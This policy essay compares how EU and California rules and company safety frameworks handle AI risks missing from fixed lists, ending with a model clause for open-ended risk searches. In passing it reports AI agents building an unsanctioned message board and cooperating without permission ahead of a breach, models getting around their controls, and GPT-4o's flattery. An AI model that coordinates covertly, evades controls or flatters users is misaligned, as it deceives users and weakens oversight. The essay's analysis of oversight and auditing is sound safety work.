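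Part of the problem is that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for something else. It includes deaths, disrupted infrastructure and "serious harm to property", which lawyers seem to understand as physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. It is also unclear whether a company must report an incident that involves only models it has never released in Europe. The case for reporting the Hugging Face breach was stronger because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, as well as the unreleased prototype.

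The Commission has indicated that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, which could make the code more important than its voluntary status suggests. But to check the open search, officials have to judge whether a company looked hard enough, which is much harder than checking whether it sent a report on time.

When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the office. Without staff to do this, officials would have to rely largely on each company's account of which risks exist.

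### What each approach gives up

A closed definition lets companies and officials predict what the law requires. A developer can plan for weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control without worrying that a prosecutor will later add political bias. A closed definition also suits the limited aim of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes as producing evidence about AI risks so that policymakers can write better rules later. But companies will mostly produce evidence about the risks the law requires them to study. If nobody has to assess manipulation, legislators will see less reason to add it.

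Predictable duties can also be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds, even a substantial one. The company must explain its approach to safeguards and follow its own framework, so it can comply easily if the framework promises little. No single fine can exceed 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer large enough to face it, although a company might pay several fines and would probably also worry about its reputation.

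The European code requires more, but companies can satisfy much of its open track with paperwork alone. A company could hold one afternoon meeting, list 30 possible risks, keep the four it has to assess, and reject the other 26 with a sentence each saying that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. It would have completed every step, and its framework would look the same as that of a company that spent three months searching.

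The AI Office could still check, because companies must keep records of their key decisions and provide them on request. Finding the same sentence twenty-six times in those records would be a bad sign. The public can't make the same check, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Publishing the rejected risks and the reasons for rejecting them would let outside researchers challenge those decisions, and would usually reveal nothing dangerous.

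The code is also weaker than the chemical weapons treaty, which bans unlisted poisons, even ones no one has thought of yet. Under the code, a company's duty to keep a risk acceptable begins only after it has identified that risk. If the company misses a risk, officials have to show that its search was inadequate.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests combining the two approaches for incident reports in California. Developers would have to report specific events that anyone can recognise, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its controls, even if no harm followed. State officials could add new kinds of event without a new law. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they believed was important to public safety, public health or national security.

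That catch-all clause avoids much of the usual vagueness because a company only has to report what it believes. Companies may avoid forming a belief, so the institute also proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This could have brought the July breach, and perhaps the May warnings, to the state's attention. It would do less about the biased chatbot, which might never cause anything its developer recognised as an incident. Somebody has to look for a harm like that before there is anything to report, and of the two regimes only the European one requires this.

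## Proposals for finding risks that no list names

The European code requires companies to search for unlisted risks but leaves most of the method to them. In an assessment for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' own frameworks. Nine scored 0% on commitments to find unknown risks, and none scored more than 10%.

Researchers have proposed that companies let people search a model for risks without a list, vary the features of known risks to suggest new ones, or learn from harm after release. They have also proposed leaving a safety margin for dangers that nobody has found.

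### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

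For unknown risks, a search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the score and a search by outsiders for 30%. Both must happen before release. The framework should also explain what time, resources, model access and expertise the searchers have, and why these are adequate.

Amazon got its 10% for indicating that red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 each got 10% for the internal search and nothing for the external one, for a score of 0.7 × 10% = 7%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

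A zero for unknown risks has little effect on a company's overall ranking. They make up a fifth of the score for risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so even a perfect commitment would add only five percentage points.

These grades assess companies' written promises, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but SaferAI gave the company no credit for it because Anthropic's framework did not mention the practice and the company might have stopped. A high or low score therefore may not reflect how well a company searches for unlisted risks.

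Small differences between scores also mean little. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave OpenAI 3% for unknown risks, and SaferAI's later assessment gave it 0%. OpenAI had not published a new Preparedness Framework in between, so the change probably comes from the scorers' judgement or their revised criteria.

The scores above predate SaferAI's July 2026 update to its ratings. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applied SaferAI's indicators to newer frameworks, and its own expert panel assigned the grades. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Each grade covers a company's whole approach to risk management, so a company could do fairly well without a plan for finding unknown risks.

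### Open-ended red teaming

In most red teaming, testers know what kind of harm they are looking for, so someone testing for biological weapons risks asks the model about pathogens. In open-ended red teaming, the same person might spend a week pretending to be a lonely teenager, then a landlord choosing tenants, then a fraudster with a list of pensioners' phone numbers. They write down anything that could hurt someone, whether or not it fits a category.

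There is good reason to have both a company's staff and outsiders look for unlisted risks. Staff know how the company trained the model and can start looking early. Outsiders know about parts of life that the staff may not, and have less reason to hope that the release stays on schedule.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that people can find unlisted dangers. Testers noticed signs of emotional reliance in 2024, and others sensed a problem with the flattering update in 2025, although neither group was running a test for what it noticed.

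Searching for risks is not enough, though, because OpenAI had no rule requiring a decision about either hazard. Other companies have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% on having a way to add red-team findings to its account of how harms could happen.

Red teamers tend to miss harms that no single conversation reveals. A tester could talk for a month to a chatbot with a slight political bias and notice nothing. Some dangers appear only when many copies of a model run together, as when OpenAI's agents built a message board before the Hugging Face breach.

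### Varying the features of a risk

A search for risks can have more structure without relying on a list of topics. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk by seven features, called dimensions. The table compares Chin's profile of a CBRN attack with one possible profile of GPT-4o's flattery.

| Dimension | Question | CBRN attack | GPT-4o's flattery |
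|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the model succeed at something bad or fail at something good? | Succeeds | Fails to be honest |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | People | Both |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or several interacting? | One | One |
| Linearity | Is the path to harm direct, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Direct | Feedback |
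| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spread to others? | Stays | Mostly stays |
| Order | Is the harm a first effect or a consequence of one? | First | First |

Six of the questions have two possible answers and one has three, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. Many will be impossible or uninteresting, but a team can start from a listed risk and change one answer at a time. For example, a team that starts with deliberate poisoning and changes the answer about intent has to ask how a model could poison someone by accident. It might tell a person cleaning a bathroom to mix two products that together give off a toxic gas.

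The team then writes out the path from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. Chin calls this risk pathway modelling and avoids the more common term "threat modelling", which implies that there is an attacker. A team that starts by asking who the attacker is will probably never consider harms without one, such as the bathroom case.

Chin applied the method to six risks that people already discuss. Companies commonly test for three of them, while the other three, which include environmental and geopolitical risk, fit those tests less well. The paper therefore shows that the dimensions can describe varied dangers, but not that they can reveal a new one.

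Any fixed set of dimensions also omits some things. Chin's seven leave out how quickly a harm spreads and whether it can be reversed, although other researchers do use reversibility. How a risk is classified can also be debatable. Chin puts CBRN attacks among the risks whose harm stays mainly with those directly involved, which seems odd because most victims would be strangers to the attacker. The dimensions are useful for prompting questions, as HAZOP's guide words are, but people still have to think of the answers.

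### Learning from use and incidents

After releasing a model, a company can identify some risks from what has actually gone wrong, rather than having to imagine them all. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares the risks experts worry about with those reported in the news. It draws on risks from the documentation that developers publish with models on Hugging Face, 967 risks from researchers' frameworks, and 869 incidents recorded by January 2025.

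| Kind of harm | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Malicious use (mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation) made up a much larger share of the incidents than of the developers' concerns. This is evidence that two groups of experts can underrate the same danger, but not that either group had failed to think of it, since both mentioned it. The developers were everyone who had described risks on Hugging Face, from hobbyists to large companies, so they may overlook different risks than a frontier company's safety team would.

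The last row shows the danger of relying on incidents alone. Overreliance made up only 2% of the incident record in January 2025, seven months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. A company that ranked risks by past incidents would have put it near the bottom, although researchers were already giving it more attention. Rao and colleagues point out that slow, widespread harms are harder to trace and less likely to make the news.

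A company can look at its own data as well as the news, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users showed signs of distress. But it then needs a rule for acting on what it finds. The oil industry has such a rule, according to *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous unless the field's understanding improves greatly. When oil industry investigators discover an "unknown" risk after an accident or near miss, they try to make it "known" by documenting it formally, with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit acceptance.

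Among AI companies, Meta comes closest to having a process for finding and acting on unlisted risks. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for looking for new risks after release and 75% for having a way to act on them. Cohere also got 50% for looking but 0% for acting, so its staff could discover a new risk and have no set procedure for adding it to the framework.

Incident monitoring usually identifies a risk only after somebody has been hurt. Near misses can reveal a risk before that happens, but only if people recognise and report them. Neither is much help against a catastrophe that comes without warning.

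### Leaving a margin for what nobody has found

Collman and colleagues argue that companies should also protect people from dangers they have not found. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect and tries to get a better detector, but also allows for the mines that the detector misses. Collman and colleagues found this last kind of caution largely absent from the frameworks they reviewed, which were current in early 2025.

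Under one proposal, each company would estimate the total risk it creates, including risk from unknown sources, and stop if that total exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose a company estimates that the threats on its list have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and believes that its list covers three quarters of the total risk. The total is then 6% / 0.75 = 8%, of which 2 percentage points come from unidentified threats.

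If the company's safeguards remove 90% of the listed risk but none of the unlisted risk, the listed risk falls to 0.6% and the total is still 0.6% + 2% = 2.6%. Unlisted threats now make up more than three quarters of the remaining risk. That share grows as the company gets better at controlling the threats on its list.

The weak point is the 2%, because nobody knows how to measure it. A company eager to release a model could claim that its list covers 99% of the risk, and critics could claim 10%. Collman and colleagues accept that people would dispute the figures, and think this debate is largely the purpose of publishing them. A company that now says nothing about unlisted risk is in effect treating it as negligible, without having to defend that view.

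They make a similar point about Anthropic's early 2025 policy, which left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. A company that understands a risk poorly should be more careful, because it has reason to assume a wider range of possible harm. This part of the argument does not depend on MIRI's pessimism about superintelligence. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could still want to know how much that confidence depends on the list being complete.

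The European code already mentions safety margins, but it attaches them to the thresholds for each risk a company has identified. Such a margin helps if a company underestimates how good its model is at hacking, but not if a danger has no threshold.

A company can leave a safety margin without agreeing on a number. It can release a model to a small group first, limit what the model can do without human approval, and keep the ability to withdraw it quickly. These measures help against many dangers, including some that nobody has imagined. But they are expensive, and they don't reveal what the dangers are, so a company still has to look for them.

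### Objections to an open search

A practical objection to an open search is that it never finishes, because a team that could work through four listed threats and stop can always think of one more unlisted harm. The company can therefore fix the budget in advance. Suppose two teams of five people search for six weeks, and the number of new findings falls from 40 in the first week to three in the last. Stopping then is reasonable, although the decline shows only that these ten people are running out of ideas.

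Auditors have a harder problem, because nobody has a complete list of dangers to check a search against. They can check who searched, for how long and with what access, much as SaferAI does. They should be careful about gaps in the results, though. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that areas where they found few problems may simply be poorly explored. Similarly, a team may record no harms to children only because nobody on it thought about children.

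An auditor could also test the searchers directly by secretly training 20 harmful habits into a copy of the model. If the searchers found 14, their completeness for flaws of that kind would be 70%. The result would be weaker evidence about flaws that the auditor could not have thought of planting.

Too many findings can be as much of a problem as too few. If a search produced 1,000 entries and each took 15 minutes to read, one person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Reviewers can merge duplicates and begin with the entries that describe the worst outcomes. They will reject most of the rest, and some of those rejections will be mistakes. If they keep the rejected entries and record why they rejected each one, someone can later notice, for example, that 30 separate testers described the same minor problem.

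These methods are still limited by what the searchers can imagine. Two teams of machine-learning engineers may work separately and still overlook the same things. The remedy is to include people who know about different kinds of trouble, such as a fraud investigator, a psychiatric nurse and a secondary-school teacher. Rao and colleagues likewise recommend working with social and behavioural scientists, and note that the sources they compared leave out the views of users and affected communities. A more varied group will still miss some risks, and a company can then rely only on its margin and its incident reports.

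### A model clause

The illustrative clause below combines the four proposals and the replies to these objections. It is not quoted from any company's policy, and its numbers are only starting points.

> **Risks outside the listed categories**
>
> Before each major release, two teams of at least five people will each spend six weeks searching the model for ways it could cause serious harm. The teams will work separately, and one will come from outside the company. Both will vary the actor, the intent and the path to harm, and will not limit themselves to listed categories. They will record every harm they find before anyone judges whether it is severe, new or measurable. Staff, users and outside researchers may add concerns, incidents and near misses to the same record at any time, including during training and testing. Within 30 days of each entry, a named executive will add the risk to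 the list, order a study with a fixed end date, or reject the entry with written reasons. If the entry describes a believable route to death or serious injury, the company will not release the model or expand its use until the executive has decided. The company will not treat a model as safe merely because it reaches no listed threshold. It will publish an estimate of the risk its list misses, and the general safeguards it keeps in place for that reason. Each year, an outside reviewer will read the full record, including rejected entries, and publish an assessment.

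The second and third parts would have applied to the warnings before the Hugging Face breach. If the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in late May had recorded it, an executive would have had to decide on the warning by late June, before the breach. The executive might have dismissed it, but would have had to explain in writing why agents that cooperate without permission were not dangerous.

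The clause would also delay some harmless releases, and an employee could misuse it to hold up a product they disliked. The executive could limit both problems by rejecting a weak entry the same day, in one sentence that the outside reviewer would later read.
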